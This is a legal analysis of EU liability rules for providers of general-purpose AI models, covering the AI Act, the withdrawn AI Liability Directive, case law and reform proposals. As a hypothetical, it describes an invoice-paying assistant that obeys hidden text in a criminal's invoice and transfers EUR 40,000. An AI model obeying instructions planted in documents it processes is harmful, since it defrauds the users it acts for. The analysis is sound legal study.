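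It is less clear whether the Act's duties apply to models that a company has not released. The Act exempts a model used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission, this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. Yet Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that a model still under test carries no duties. The question is now a practical one, because in 2026 models entered other companies' systems during tests. The counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. This clearly covers the development of a released model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model the developer never releases.

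### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million.

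Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, supports this assessment. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. By contrast, the proposed directive would have given a claimant only a court order for evidence the company already held.

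A thorough investigation could therefore produce much better evidence than any private claimant could gather, but the claimant has no right to it. The regulation gives only the provider under investigation access to the Commission's file, mostly through outside lawyers and experts who may not use the documents for unrelated purposes. It has no procedure for an injured person to see the file, and no rule that treats a finding of infringement as proof of fault in a civil case. A published decision might still help victims, since they would learn of the breach from it.

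The Commission made its first requests for information in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The Commission did not name the companies at the time, but Uuk told Jahangir that the news service MLex had since identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

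The Omnibus did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the fines for model providers. Its main change to enforcement is that the AI Office now supervises both the model and the system built on it when the same company or corporate group develops both, as with a chatbot from the model's developer. Some exceptions apply, such as systems in regulated products. In the banking case, a separate software firm built the fraud tool, so a national authority still supervises the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model behind it.

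### What the Act gives an injured person

Unlike EU data-protection law, the AI Act gives people no right to compensation when a breach of it harms them. Anyone harmed because a provider skipped the testing required by Article 55 would have to base a claim on some other law.

The victim can complain under the Act, which lets any person or organisation report a suspected infringement to a national authority, whether or not it affected them. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool and another for whistleblowers. A complaint costs little and might prompt an investigation that gets a dangerous model fixed. But Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the authority does not have to investigate or even reply, and that the Act provides no court oversight of how it handles the complaint. Downstream providers, such as the software firm in the banking case, have a separate channel for reporting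 the model's developer. If the firm's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing the proceedings without a decision on penalties, but the customer who lost the money has no equivalent right.

Article 86 adds a limited right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejected job applicant could use it to learn from the employer what part the ranking played in her rejection and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission, the explanation would not cover how the system arrived at the ranking. Only the employer, as the deployer, would owe her the explanation, not the company that built the system or the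 model. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, she probably could not insist on it before December 2027. The bank's customer could not use Article 86 because fraud detection is not a high-risk use.

Consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act on behalf of many people. This could help where individual losses are small, but such actions are expensive and hard to fund, and an organisation can win compensation for its members only if a law entitles them to it. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, the Act's drafters deliberately left out stronger remedies, partly because they expected the proposed AI Liability Directive to provide them. The Commission withdrew that proposal before it gained the power to fine model providers.

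## July 2024: whether the new duties protect individual victims

In July 2024 Parliament and the national governments were still considering the proposed directive, so they could adapt it to the final AI Act. On 24 July, twelve days after the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the Commission's staff sent the governments a redraft of the directive and a note on new duties in the Act that the directive might need to mention. These included the duties to document general-purpose models (Article 53) and to test and secure those with systemic risk (Article 55).

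In the note, the European Commission explained that Article 4 of the directive listed a requirement of the AI Act only if that requirement was "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". Lawyers call this protective purpose. Suppose a law requires ferries to carry livestock in pens to stop disease spreading, and a ferry without pens loses a farmer's sheep overboard in a storm. The ferry company broke the law, but the law was meant to prevent disease, so the breach doesn't help the farmer's claim. If Article 55 protects only society at large, a breach of it likewise doesn't help the claims of people harmed by a badly tested model.

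### The note and the redraft

The officials described what Articles 53 and 55 require and concluded that the duties safeguard "societal interests rather than addressing individual harm". That conclusion alone would have decided the question against victims, but two paragraphs later they asked whether the duties were directly intended to protect against a claimant's damage, and whether Article 4 should name those duties. They had said at the start that the note was not a Commission position on amending the directive.

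The officials asked the same question about four other additions to the Act. One was the duty of companies using high-risk systems to have competent people oversee those systems. They came close to answering yes for this duty, because a well-trained overseer with the authority to suspend the system could prevent harm.

The European Commission's redraft, *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024), mostly makes editorial changes, such as replacing "user" with "deployer" and correcting references to the Act's renumbered articles. Article 4(3) now separately lists a deployer's failure to monitor a system or suspend its use, although the 2022 text already covered it. The redraft does not cite Articles 53 or 55 of the Act, and none of its own articles mentions general-purpose models.

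This omission probably means that the officials updated the references and left the harder choices to the negotiations, not that the Commission had settled the question. The redraft also leaves out the oversight duty, for which the officials had made a good case. A study for the European Parliament examined the question of general-purpose models that September.

### What a victim could already do

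The directive did not have to name model providers to cover claims against them, because Article 4(1) applied to "the fault of the defendant", whoever that was. In a companion note of the same day, the European Commission confirmed that victims could use the directive to bring a fault-based claim against the provider of a model on which someone else had built an AI system.

In one respect, the model provider would even have been more exposed to liability than the company that built the finished system. The rejected job applicant could have used the presumption of causation against the recruitment software company only for breaches listed in Article 4(2). Against the developer of the underlying model, she could have relied on a breach of any EU or national duty of care meant to prevent her kind of damage.

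If the finished system was not high-risk, Article 4(5) also required that causation be excessively difficult to prove. A claimant who could not see inside the model would often have met this condition.

So victims had some recourse even though general-purpose models were not mentioned. They could sue and could benefit from the presumption, but it was uncertain whether a breach of Article 55 would count as the kind of fault Article 4(1) required. They also had no clear right to see the model provider's records, and a breach would be hard to show without them.

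It would also have mattered whether an amendment used a closed or an open list of breaches. Under Article 4(2), a system provider's fault counted "only where" the claimant proved a listed breach. Article 4(3), on deployers, lacked the word "only", and recital 26 confirmed that breaches of other duties could count against them. If the drafters had put Article 55 into a closed list for model providers, victims would have gained one certain ground but could no longer have relied on any other duty, including the general duty to take reasonable care. An open list like the one for deployers would have avoided this.

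### Whether disclosure reached model developers

Article 3 let a court order "a provider" to disclose evidence, and Article 2 took the definition of "provider" from the AI Act. The final Act's definition, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers anyone who "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" and places it on the market. Read literally, the updated directive therefore let courts order model developers to disclose evidence, although nobody had amended Article 3 for that purpose.

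Recital 19 supports the literal reading because it describes the people subject to disclosure as those the AI Act already obliges to document or record information. Model providers fit that description. However, the explanatory memorandum refers to requests to "the provider of an AI system", and the officials kept that phrase when they updated the text. The evidence also had to be about "a specific high-risk AI system", and a developer could object that its records describe a model that thousands of systems use.

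The objection is fairly weak when the system's faults come from the model. If a recruitment tool ranks women lower because of the language model inside it, the model's training records are evidence about that tool. A court could reasonably have ordered the model's developer to produce them, though some judges would have hesitated.

For systems that were not high-risk, such as the bank's fraud detector, the wider definition changed nothing, however capable the underlying model.

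The European Commission had given two reasons for the limits, and neither applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The first, according to the memorandum, was that claimants could not request evidence from parties with no duties under the AI Act, who would "therefore have no access to the evidence". The final Act does give these providers duties, so they hold records. The second reason was to spare companies with less risky products the same paperwork, but Articles 53 and 55 require model providers to keep records whether their customers build recruitment tools or recipe apps.

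A victim also could not expect to get the records from the regulator, because the European Union's *Article 55* (2024) requires the authorities to treat any documents they obtain from a provider as confidential. The victim would have to get the records from the provider.

### Which duties could protect a victim

The officials' remark about societal interests covers eight duties together, four in Article 53 and four in Article 55, but these duties differ a good deal.

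The first two conditions of Article 4(1) offer a way to sort the new duties. A duty must be meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, and breaching it must be capable of changing the output. Recitals 22 and 25 of the directive give failure to file documents with an authority as an example that meets neither condition.

The technical documentation required by Article 53 does not protect individual victims, because providers give it to the authorities on request and a model behaves the same whether or not its documentation is complete. The public summary of training content does not protect them either, for similar reasons.

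The duty to have a copyright policy is different. The officials' description is hard to defend here because copyright belongs to particular authors and publishers. If a chatbot reproduces a novelist's book, the novelist suffers the harm that the duty is meant to prevent. But the duty does not help someone who loses money because of a faulty banking tool.

The duty to inform downstream providers lies in between. According to the European Commission, it is meant to help companies that build high-risk systems meet their own requirements, so it protects victims only indirectly. But Article 4(2) already counted a failure to make a high-risk system as transparent as the Act requires as a breach that could support a victim's claim. The Act requires that transparency partly so that businesses using the system can understand it. Under the proposal, then, information passed between companies could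 already be treated as protecting an outsider. A model provider that hides a known weakness from the firm building a recruitment tool commits a very similar failure. The argument is weaker for a fraud detector, which has no high-risk requirements to meet.

The argument that the Article 55 duties protect individual victims is weakest for incident reporting. A report comes after the harm, so it cannot protect the person hurt in that incident, though it might protect the next person. Article 4(2) drew a similar line for high-risk systems, counting a failure to correct or recall a dangerous system but not a failure to tell the authorities about it.

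The duties to test models and mitigate risks are the strongest candidates for protecting individual victims because they can change the model. If testers discover that hidden text in a document can take control of a model, the developer can retrain it or add a filter before release. The officials wrote that testing deals with risks before companies build the model into many systems. For high-risk systems, Article 4(2) already counted inadequate robustness as a relevant breach.

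Article 55, however, requires adversarial testing to find and reduce *systemic* risks. A developer might test thoroughly for help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks but never try to trick the model into making a payment. It could then argue that it had fully complied with Article 55, and the victim would have to show that this kind of manipulation was also a systemic risk.

The cybersecurity duty also has a counterpart in Article 4(2). If an intruder secretly alters a poorly protected model, the change directly affects its output. The presumption is harder to apply when a thief copies the model and uses it for fraud, because the copy may work exactly as its developer designed it to.

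### Society and individuals in the texts

The contrast between society and individuals is also hard to reconcile with the directive's own wording. According to recital 2, the AI Act's requirements "address societal concerns", and Article 4(2) treats five groups of those requirements as protecting individual claimants. These provisions are consistent, just as a rule that cars must have working brakes serves road safety in general and also protects the pedestrian in front of the car. The point of recital 2 is that the Act aims to prevent damage and does not compensate anyone for it.

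Victims can also argue from the definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The directive defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct meant to avoid damage to interests such as life, physical integrity, property and fundamental rights. Both definitions cover safety and fundamental rights, which are interests of individuals. Someone injured when a model helps to disable a hospital's computers could fairly argue that Article 55 is meant to prevent such harm.

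The definition of systemic risk does not mention property. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions "economic security", but alongside democratic processes and public security, which suggests it means the economy as a whole rather than one person's savings. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A victim could argue that large-scale harm consists of many individual harms, and that it would be strange to protect the public against mass fraud but none of the people defrauded. This argument has some force, but a court could still hold that Article 55 leaves ordinary, isolated losses to other laws.

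### When a public rule also protects individuals

National courts have long dealt with such questions. Under Paragraph 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who negligently harms another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay compensation. That list does not include purely financial loss, so someone who has suffered only such a loss usually has to rely on Paragraph 823(2), which applies when the defendant has infringed "a statute which is intended to protect another person".

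The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, describes how German courts apply this test. The legislature must have meant to protect individuals or particular groups against harm to a particular interest, though this can be a secondary aim. German courts also consider whether the legislature might have wanted a breach to lead to liability.

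In the Netherlands, Article 6:163 of the Civil Code rules out compensation if the standard the defendant breached does not serve to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. This applies to Dutch fault claims generally, not just those based on a statute. However, the standard can be unwritten, such as the care people owe each other in ordinary dealings, so a claimant who cannot rely on Article 55 may still have another basis for the claim.

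The proposed directive's test might have been stricter than the German one because it required a duty to be "directly" intended to protect against the damage. A German court could have held a company liable under a statute that protects individuals as a secondary aim, but the proposal did not settle whether such an aim was direct enough for the presumption to apply.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has sometimes found that rules that appear to serve only the public also protect individuals. In the case most helpful to victims, a German buyer sued Mercedes-Benz over software that reduced his diesel car's exhaust controls in cold weather, in breach of EU emission limits. Those limits exist to keep the air clean, whereas the buyer was complaining about a loss he said the car had caused him. In *The purchaser of a vehicle equipped with an unlawful defeat device* (2023), the court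 held that the rules protected him too, and that member states had to give such buyers a right to compensation.

The Mercedes-Benz ruling depended on the certificate of compliance that EU law required the manufacturer to give each buyer. The Court held that this certificate created a direct link between the two. A model provider gives the public no such certificate. The closest equivalent is the information that Article 53 requires it to give companies building on its model. The Court's reasoning would therefore be more useful to a software firm that builds on the model than to that firm's customers.

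A later diesel case, *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), also helps victims. Volkswagen argued that it was not liable because the German vehicle authority would have approved its software if asked. The Court of Justice held that neither a real nor a hypothetical approval could excuse the manufacturer from compensating buyers. By analogy, a model provider could not escape a claim just by pointing out that the AI Office had read its Model Report and raised no objection. The German court that referred the case also accepted that the rules protected buyers against purely financial loss.

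The defendant in *Schmitt* was closer to the position of a model provider, because it had no direct dealings with the victim. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in 2008 that a French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German inspection company that had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. TÜV had made eight announced visits over ten years and had never inspected the implants or the manufacturer's business records. A German appeal court rejected her claim because it thought the inspections were not meant to protect patients.

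The Court of Justice disagreed about the purpose, holding that the inspection company's involvement was meant to protect the people who would use the devices. But that purpose alone did not give them a claim under EU law, since a directive can aim to protect people without granting them rights when an inspector fails. Whether Schmitt could get compensation depended on German law, provided that its rules did not make EU law ineffective or treat it less favourably than domestic law.

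This helps victims of AI more than it first appears, because Article 4(1) did not require the AI Act to create a right to compensation. National law had to supply that right, and the breached duty only had to be intended to protect against the damage that occurred. Like the implant inspections, adversarial testing is a safety check on something that ordinary people will use. But the comparison is limited because the preamble to the medical devices directive expressly mentions patients, users and third parties, while Article 55 is about systemic risk.

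An older judgment deals with regulations, and the AI Act is also a regulation. Two Spanish grape producers, Muñoz and its parent company, complained several times to the British inspectorate that importers were selling grapes under the wrong variety names. The inspectorate did nothing, so the producers went to court. The Court of Justice (2002) held that traders must be able to enforce the quality rules against competitors in civil proceedings. It reasoned that regulations by their nature give individuals rights that national courts must protect, and that private lawsuits supplement the work of public inspectors.

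Someone harmed by AI could make a similar argument about the AI Office. However, the grape producers wanted a court to stop the mislabelling, not to compensate them. They were also competitors relying on rules whose stated purpose included fair competition. The case shows that public supervision does not rule out private claims, but it does not establish that every breach of a regulation entitles everyone affected to damages.

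The main authority on the other side is the Court of Justice's *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique and Premier ministre* (2022), in which someone sought compensation from the French state for damage caused by air pollution above the EU's limits. The Court decided that the limits were not intended to give rights to the individuals harmed. Richelle (2023) notes in *C-61/21 Ministre de la Transition Écologique* that this went against the advice of the Court's Advocate General, the independent member who gives an opinion before judgment. The Court had earlier held that EU rules on banking supervision gave depositors no claim against a state whose authorities supervised a bank badly.

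A model provider would rely heavily on the pollution case. Although air-quality limits protect everybody's health, the Court treated that protection as a general objective, and Article 55 is worded in similarly general terms. But the claimants in the pollution and banking cases were suing a state, and a state is liable only if the rule was intended to confer rights on individuals. The directive would have applied a different test to a company whose own conduct had contributed to the harm.

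On balance, the officials' statement was too broad. There is a good case that the testing, mitigation and security duties protect people whose life, health or fundamental rights are harmed when a large-scale risk materialises. The case is much weaker for a financial loss that affects one person, and a court without guidance from the legislature could well have followed the officials on that point.

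### The payment assistant under the proposed text

Suppose firm A releases a model with systemic risk and skips the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. Firm B uses the model to build an assistant that reads and pays invoices, which is not a high-risk use. C uses the assistant to pay the builders renovating her house. A criminal sends her an invoice with hidden text instructing the assistant to transfer EUR 40,000 to a new account, and the assistant does. The criminal disappears and firm B is insolvent, so C sues firm A.

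The product liability rules do not cover her purely financial loss, so she has to bring a fault-based claim. The directive would have applied because the assistant made the payment on its own.

First, C doesn't know about the missing tests. She asks firm A for its records, and it refuses. A court cannot order disclosure under Article 3 because the assistant is not high-risk, and without an order, firm A's refusal does not create a presumption of fault. C could hire an expert to send the same invoice to the model. If the trick works again, that shows the model is vulnerable to it, but not that firm A failed to test the model. Firm A may also have updated the model by then.

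Even if she learns of the omission, perhaps from a published Commission decision, she still has to show that firm A breached a duty meant to prevent her kind of damage. Firm A can reply that Article 55 concerns large-scale harm and quote the July 2024 note. In Germany that argument could defeat her claim, because her loss is purely financial and she probably needs Article 55 to count as a protective statute. In the Netherlands she could argue that a careful developer tests for well-known tricks before letting other companies build payment tools on its model. That unwritten standard would be meant to protect people in her position, so she might not need Article 55.

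If she meets this condition, the remaining ones are easier. Tests for hidden instructions might well have exposed the weakness, so it is reasonably likely that skipping them influenced the assistant's behaviour. The transfer itself caused the loss. Because the assistant is not high-risk, the court must also find it excessively difficult for her to prove causation. Firm A might point out that her expert reproduced the attack without much trouble. But she cannot show what firm A would have found and fixed if it had run the tests, and the company holds most of the evidence on that.

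The court would then presume that the missing tests led to the wrong output, and firm A could try to rebut the presumption. Its best defence might be to show that fully tested models from other developers make the same error when given the same invoice. In that case, C would probably have lost the money even if firm A had done the tests.

### The same claim with the gap closed

Suppose the legislature had extended Article 3 to the records of providers of models with systemic risk and had listed Article 55 in Article 4 as a duty whose breach counts.

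The rules on evidence change most. C still has to make her claim plausible, but she can do this with the invoice, the bank statement and proof that the assistant ran on firm A's model. If firm A refuses her request for its test records, the court can order it to hand over the part that deals with manipulation. If the records show that firm A ran no tests for manipulation, she has proved the breach. If firm A defies an order made after she has sued, the court presumes the breach.

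Firm A might answer that it has no records to disclose. This answer could have protected a provider of a high-risk system under the 2022 proposal, but Article 55 requires companies to document their adversarial testing as well as carry it out, so missing records would themselves be a breach. The missing records could not have caused the transfer, but a court could infer from them that nobody had run the tests.

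The directive helps C more with her evidence than with her legal position. Firm A could no longer argue that Article 55 protects only society, but it could still argue that the article does not protect against financial loss, since the directive required every duty to be intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The legislature would have had to specify the kinds of damage it meant to settle this. The directive also created no new claims (recital 23), so in Germany C would still have to sue under Paragraph 823(2). A German court would find it hard to deny that Article 55 protects individuals once an EU directive had treated it that way, but it could still question whether that protection covers financial loss.

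The other conditions stay the same, and firm A may still show that testing would have made no difference. Firm A could also blame firm B for letting the assistant pay large sums to unknown accounts without asking the customer. The directive left the division of liability between several wrongdoers to national law. In countries where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, C could recover the full EUR 40,000 from firm A. Because firm B is insolvent, firm A would probably have to pay firm B's share as well.

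## 2022 to 2024: proposals to cover model providers and the arguments over them

The Commission's staff left general-purpose models out of their July 2024 redraft, but others had already suggested how to include them. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina in Germany, did so in a 2022 academic paper. He had changed some of his views by September 2024, when he returned to the subject in a study for the European Parliament. Between the paper and the study, the Future of Life Institute asked for stricter rules than Hacker ever did.

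### Hacker's paper: liability that depends on the use

Hacker published the paper in November 2022 and revised it in July 2023, after ChatGPT's release and while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The national governments' draft of the Act would have put a general-purpose system under the full high-risk rules if anybody might use it for a high-risk purpose. Hacker pointed out that this describes almost every such system, including many open-source tools, and that the stricter liability rules would then have applied automatically. He preferred Parliament's draft, but it still required developers to assess their models' risks in advance. He thought they would end up describing thousands of imaginable uses, most of which nobody would try.

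He wanted liability to follow the actual use instead. The rules for high-risk systems would cover a language model inside a CV-ranking tool but not the same model inside a recipe app. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends regulating by use and impact, though it finds that generative AI's supply chain does not fit the assumptions behind existing rules.

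Hacker, however, wanted liability law to cover more uses than those on the AI Act's high-risk list, including self-driving cars, emotion recognition and most insurance pricing. The list is based on risk to society as a whole, while liability law compensates individuals. If an application seriously harms five people in a population of one million, a regulator may reasonably treat it as low-risk, but those five still need a way to recover their losses. The same reasoning would support adding a bank's fraud detector, since even a rare mistake can leave a customer without money for weeks.

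For high-risk uses he proposed "truly strict" liability, under which a claimant would have to prove only that the system caused the damage. He added "truly" because he regards product liability as nominally strict but largely based on fault. To prove that software is defectively designed, a claimant usually has to show that the manufacturer should have designed it differently, which comes close to proving a breach of duty.

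Under truly strict liability, the developer of a recruitment tool would owe compensation to every unqualified applicant it rejected, even if the tool worked perfectly. Hacker therefore limited strict liability to systems that should harm nobody when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For recruitment or credit scoring, the court would presume fault and causation, and the company could argue in its defence that the system worked well and the rejection was justified.

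He proposed similar presumptions for small companies and for uses that are not high-risk. A court would therefore have presumed fault from the start in the case of C, who lost EUR 40,000 through the payment assistant. Under the Commission's proposal, a court would have presumed fault only if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence.

### The Future of Life Institute: strict liability for any use

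In November 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) called for strict liability for general-purpose systems, whatever people use them for. The term included the underlying models and covered anything above 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission later chose the same figure as a rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model. The proposal would have covered Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download, and many less capable models.

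Fernandez argued that a claimant should not have to explain how a model works when its own developers often cannot. Experts help judges understand complicated technology in patent cases, but Fernandez replied that machine learning experts would also struggle to say why a large model produced a particular output. Courts applying a fault-based rule would also have to decide, without an accepted standard, how much care is enough. They would not have to decide this under strict liability.

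The point about standards was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Article 55 and the Code of Practice have since described what a careful developer of the most capable models should do. A judge can find out whether a company tested its model without understanding the model's inner workings. Causation is a harder problem, and strict liability does not remove it. C would still have to show that her loss came from firm A's model and not from the software that firm B built around it. To address this, Fernandez proposed making the companies in the chain jointly liable, so that the victim could recover the whole loss and leave the companies to divide it among themselves.

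Strict liability for every use would also run into the problem Hacker had found with recruitment tools. When a language model ranks job applicants, most of them do not get the job, and without a special defence the model's developer would have to compensate applicants for justified rejections as well as unfair ones.

Citizens who answered the Commission's public consultation preferred strict liability, but most businesses did not. Fernandez wrote that respondents in general preferred it.

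Another recommendation was for courts to divide responsibility partly by what each company knew. As evidence, they could use model cards, in which developers describe their models' abilities and weaknesses. In its card for GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI warned that the model could write vulnerable code. A software firm sued over such code could use the card to show that OpenAI knew of the risk, while OpenAI could reply that it had warned the firm. But developers might then publish less about their models' faults.

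### The 2024 study for Parliament

Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for a second impact assessment because the Commission had finished its own before the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were final. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, a central question was whether the proposed AI Liability Directive was still needed alongside the product rules. Hacker, in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, answered specific research questions rather than redoing the whole assessment. He concluded that the directive was still needed because the product rules do not cover discrimination, damage to professional property or purely financial loss.

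He also thought the Commission had examined too few options. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists some it had neglected, including strict liability with capped compensation and a full reversal of the burden of proof that the defendant could still rebut. He found the Commission's comparison of costs and benefits too short, especially for strict liability.

Hacker compared the benefits of easier compensation and better enforcement with the risk of discouraging innovation, especially in small firms. Strict liability would make companies bear the costs they cause, but it might invite frivolous lawsuits, particularly over harm that is hard to measure in money. Companies might also withhold products that would have helped people. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* objects that Hacker did not show how to balance these effects. The objection is fair, though he did not recommend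 strict liability outright and asked for a more detailed assessment of it.

His main proposal was a category of "high-impact" AI systems. LexBlog reports that it would have included the AI Act's high-risk systems, general-purpose AI, vehicles and other transport systems that the Act leaves to separate rules, and insurance other than life and health. Disclosure of evidence under Article 3 and the rules in Article 4(2) to (4) would have applied to the whole category.

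This would have let a court order disclosure in C's case even though her payment assistant was not high-risk, and she would not have had to show that causation was excessively difficult to prove. But LexBlog's list refers to general-purpose AI *systems*, which under the AI Act are systems that can themselves serve many purposes, such as a chatbot. A payment assistant has one purpose, so it might have fallen outside the category even though it runs on a general-purpose model. According to another account of the European Parliament study, Hacker suggested that the directive explicitly include general-purpose *models* such as GPT-4. That version would have covered firm A regardless of what firm B had built.

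The presumption of causation would have applied when a provider breached one of three duties in Article 55. According to MediaLaws, these were evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks, and documenting serious incidents (Article 55(1)(c)). The selection is strange because it includes incident reporting, which comes too late to prevent the harm, and omits cybersecurity, which the Commission had already listed for high-risk systems.

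MediaLaws raised a different objection, that nobody could yet say what mitigating systemic risks required. The Code of Practice, then a draft, now partly specifies those requirements.

Hacker also proposed making evidence easier to obtain. A claimant would have needed to show only that she suffered harm and that an AI system was involved, and perhaps that a link between them was not implausible. C could have done that with her invoice and bank statement. The company would have had to present the evidence in a form that a consumer or her lawyer could understand. Competitors would not have benefited from these easier rules, because they might sue to learn trade secrets. MediaLaws notes that a claimant who is not a competitor today can become one later, so courts would also need to restrict what claimants do with the documents.

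Finally, Hacker proposed turning the directive into a regulation that covered all software. Lawyers would not have to argue over whether a program counts as AI, and companies would face the same text in every member state. Linklaters called this one of the most controversial parts of the study, because a regulation would intrude much further into national liability law.

Hacker had wanted a single regulation since 2022, but he had changed his mind about general-purpose models. His earlier paper applied the high-risk rules to them only when they were put to a high-risk use, whereas the study applied the rules on disclosure and causation to them regardless of use. He had also become more cautious about strict liability, moving from a detailed proposal to a request for further assessment.

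He most likely changed his position on models because the AI Act now contained duties written for their developers. In 2023 he had complained that developers would have to guess at every possible use, whereas Article 55 requires them to examine the model's own capabilities. The change was also smaller than it appears, because Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and he had already suggested in 2023 that the heaviest obligations should fall only on the most important models.

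### Comparing the drafting choices

These proposals combine several choices that legislators could make separately.

| Choice | Model providers affected | What the claimant would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name Article 55 in Article 4 | Those with systemic-risk models | The breach, without a new right to see the records |
| Extend Article 3 to model records | Any the law names, if they keep records under the AI Act | That the records show a breach of a duty meant to protect the claimant |
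| Do both | Mainly those with systemic-risk models | That the duty covers this kind of damage, and that the output caused it |
| Impose strict liability | Any the law names | That the model caused damage the law compensates |

Naming Article 55 would answer the objection that it protects only "societal interests". But naming it would do little by itself for most victims, who would still need the provider's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds it unclear whether claimants can get them without the directive. Disclosure alone would be more useful, because a claimant with the records may find a breach of an ordinary duty of care even if Article 55 does not help. Where national law has no suitable duty, however, the court could not award compensation even if the records proved the provider was careless.

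Strict liability is simpler for claimants but harder to draft. Legislators would have to specify which uses it covers, whether it includes purely financial loss, and what happens when a system causes harm while working as intended. They would also have had to rewrite Article 1 of the proposed directive, which applied only to fault-based claims. Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, and new strict-liability proposals followed in 2026.

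The choice between covering all general-purpose models and only those with systemic risk depends partly on the type of liability. A fault-based rule tied to Article 55 cannot cover smaller developers, because they have no duties under that article, but strict liability could cover all developers because it doesn't require a breach.

Starting with providers of models with systemic risk would impose few new administrative costs because they already have to keep detailed safety records, and they can usually afford to pay compensation. But it would leave some victims of smaller models without help, even though a small model that sends someone's savings to a criminal does as much damage as a large one. Which victims were left out would depend on a computing threshold that was not designed to measure the harm a model can do to one person.

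### Who can prevent the harm

The case for holding a model's developer liable rests largely on the developer's knowledge and control of the model. The developer trained it, has the test results and can retrain it. If a thousand companies build payment tools on the model, the developer can fix a weakness once for all of them. If each company spent EUR 20,000 on testing, they would spend EUR 20 million in total and still be unable to change the model.

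Downstream firms control some precautions that model providers do not. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes model providers as generally having more technical expertise and money, while the companies that build and use the systems are better placed to understand how people will use them. Firm B could have made its assistant ask the customer before paying any new account. Firm A could not have added that step, which might have prevented C's EUR 40,000 loss whatever the model did.

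*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests dividing the system into layers and holding each company responsible for the layers it controls. Firm B would then not be responsible for faults in a model it cannot change, even if a contract named it as the owner of the assistant. The principle is sensible, but it does not settle C's case, in which both layers failed. The model would probably have ignored the hidden instruction if it had been better tested, and a better-designed assistant would have stopped the payment even if the model had followed the instruction.

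C also cannot tell from outside which layer was at fault. This is the main argument for letting her recover the full amount from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Hacker's study suggested presuming equal shares, so that firms A and B would each bear EUR 20,000. That rule is easy to apply, but the shares would depend on the number of liable companies. If the bank were also liable, firm A's share would fall to about EUR 13,300 even though its model was no safer. Firm A's share should rise if firm B can show that most of the fault lay in the model, but firm B also needs the model's records to show this.

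### What liability does to the decision to test

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing harm worth EUR 500 million. A test costing EUR 2 million a year would lead to fixes that cut this chance to 0.5%. The test would prevent an average of EUR 2.5 million of harm a year, so it is worth running.

The provider decides based on its own costs. If victims recover 30% of their losses from the provider, the test lowers the provider's expected compensation bill by EUR 0.75 million, which is less than the test costs, so the provider skips it. If they recover 90%, the test saves the provider EUR 2.25 million, which is more than the test costs, so the provider runs it. The decision changes at 80%, where the saving equals the cost of the test.

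This example assumes that the provider pays the same share of any loss whether or not it ran the test, as it would under strict liability. It also assumes that the provider knows the probabilities, can afford to pay, cares only about its average costs, and has no other reason to test, such as the risk of a fine or of losing customers.

Fines can change the result. Suppose a provider that skips the test has a 10% chance each year of a EUR 15 million fine, which adds EUR 1.5 million to the expected cost of skipping it. Together with the EUR 0.75 million from liability, this makes the test worthwhile even though victims recover only 30%. Strong public enforcement can therefore make up for weak liability in preventing harm, but fines do not compensate victims.

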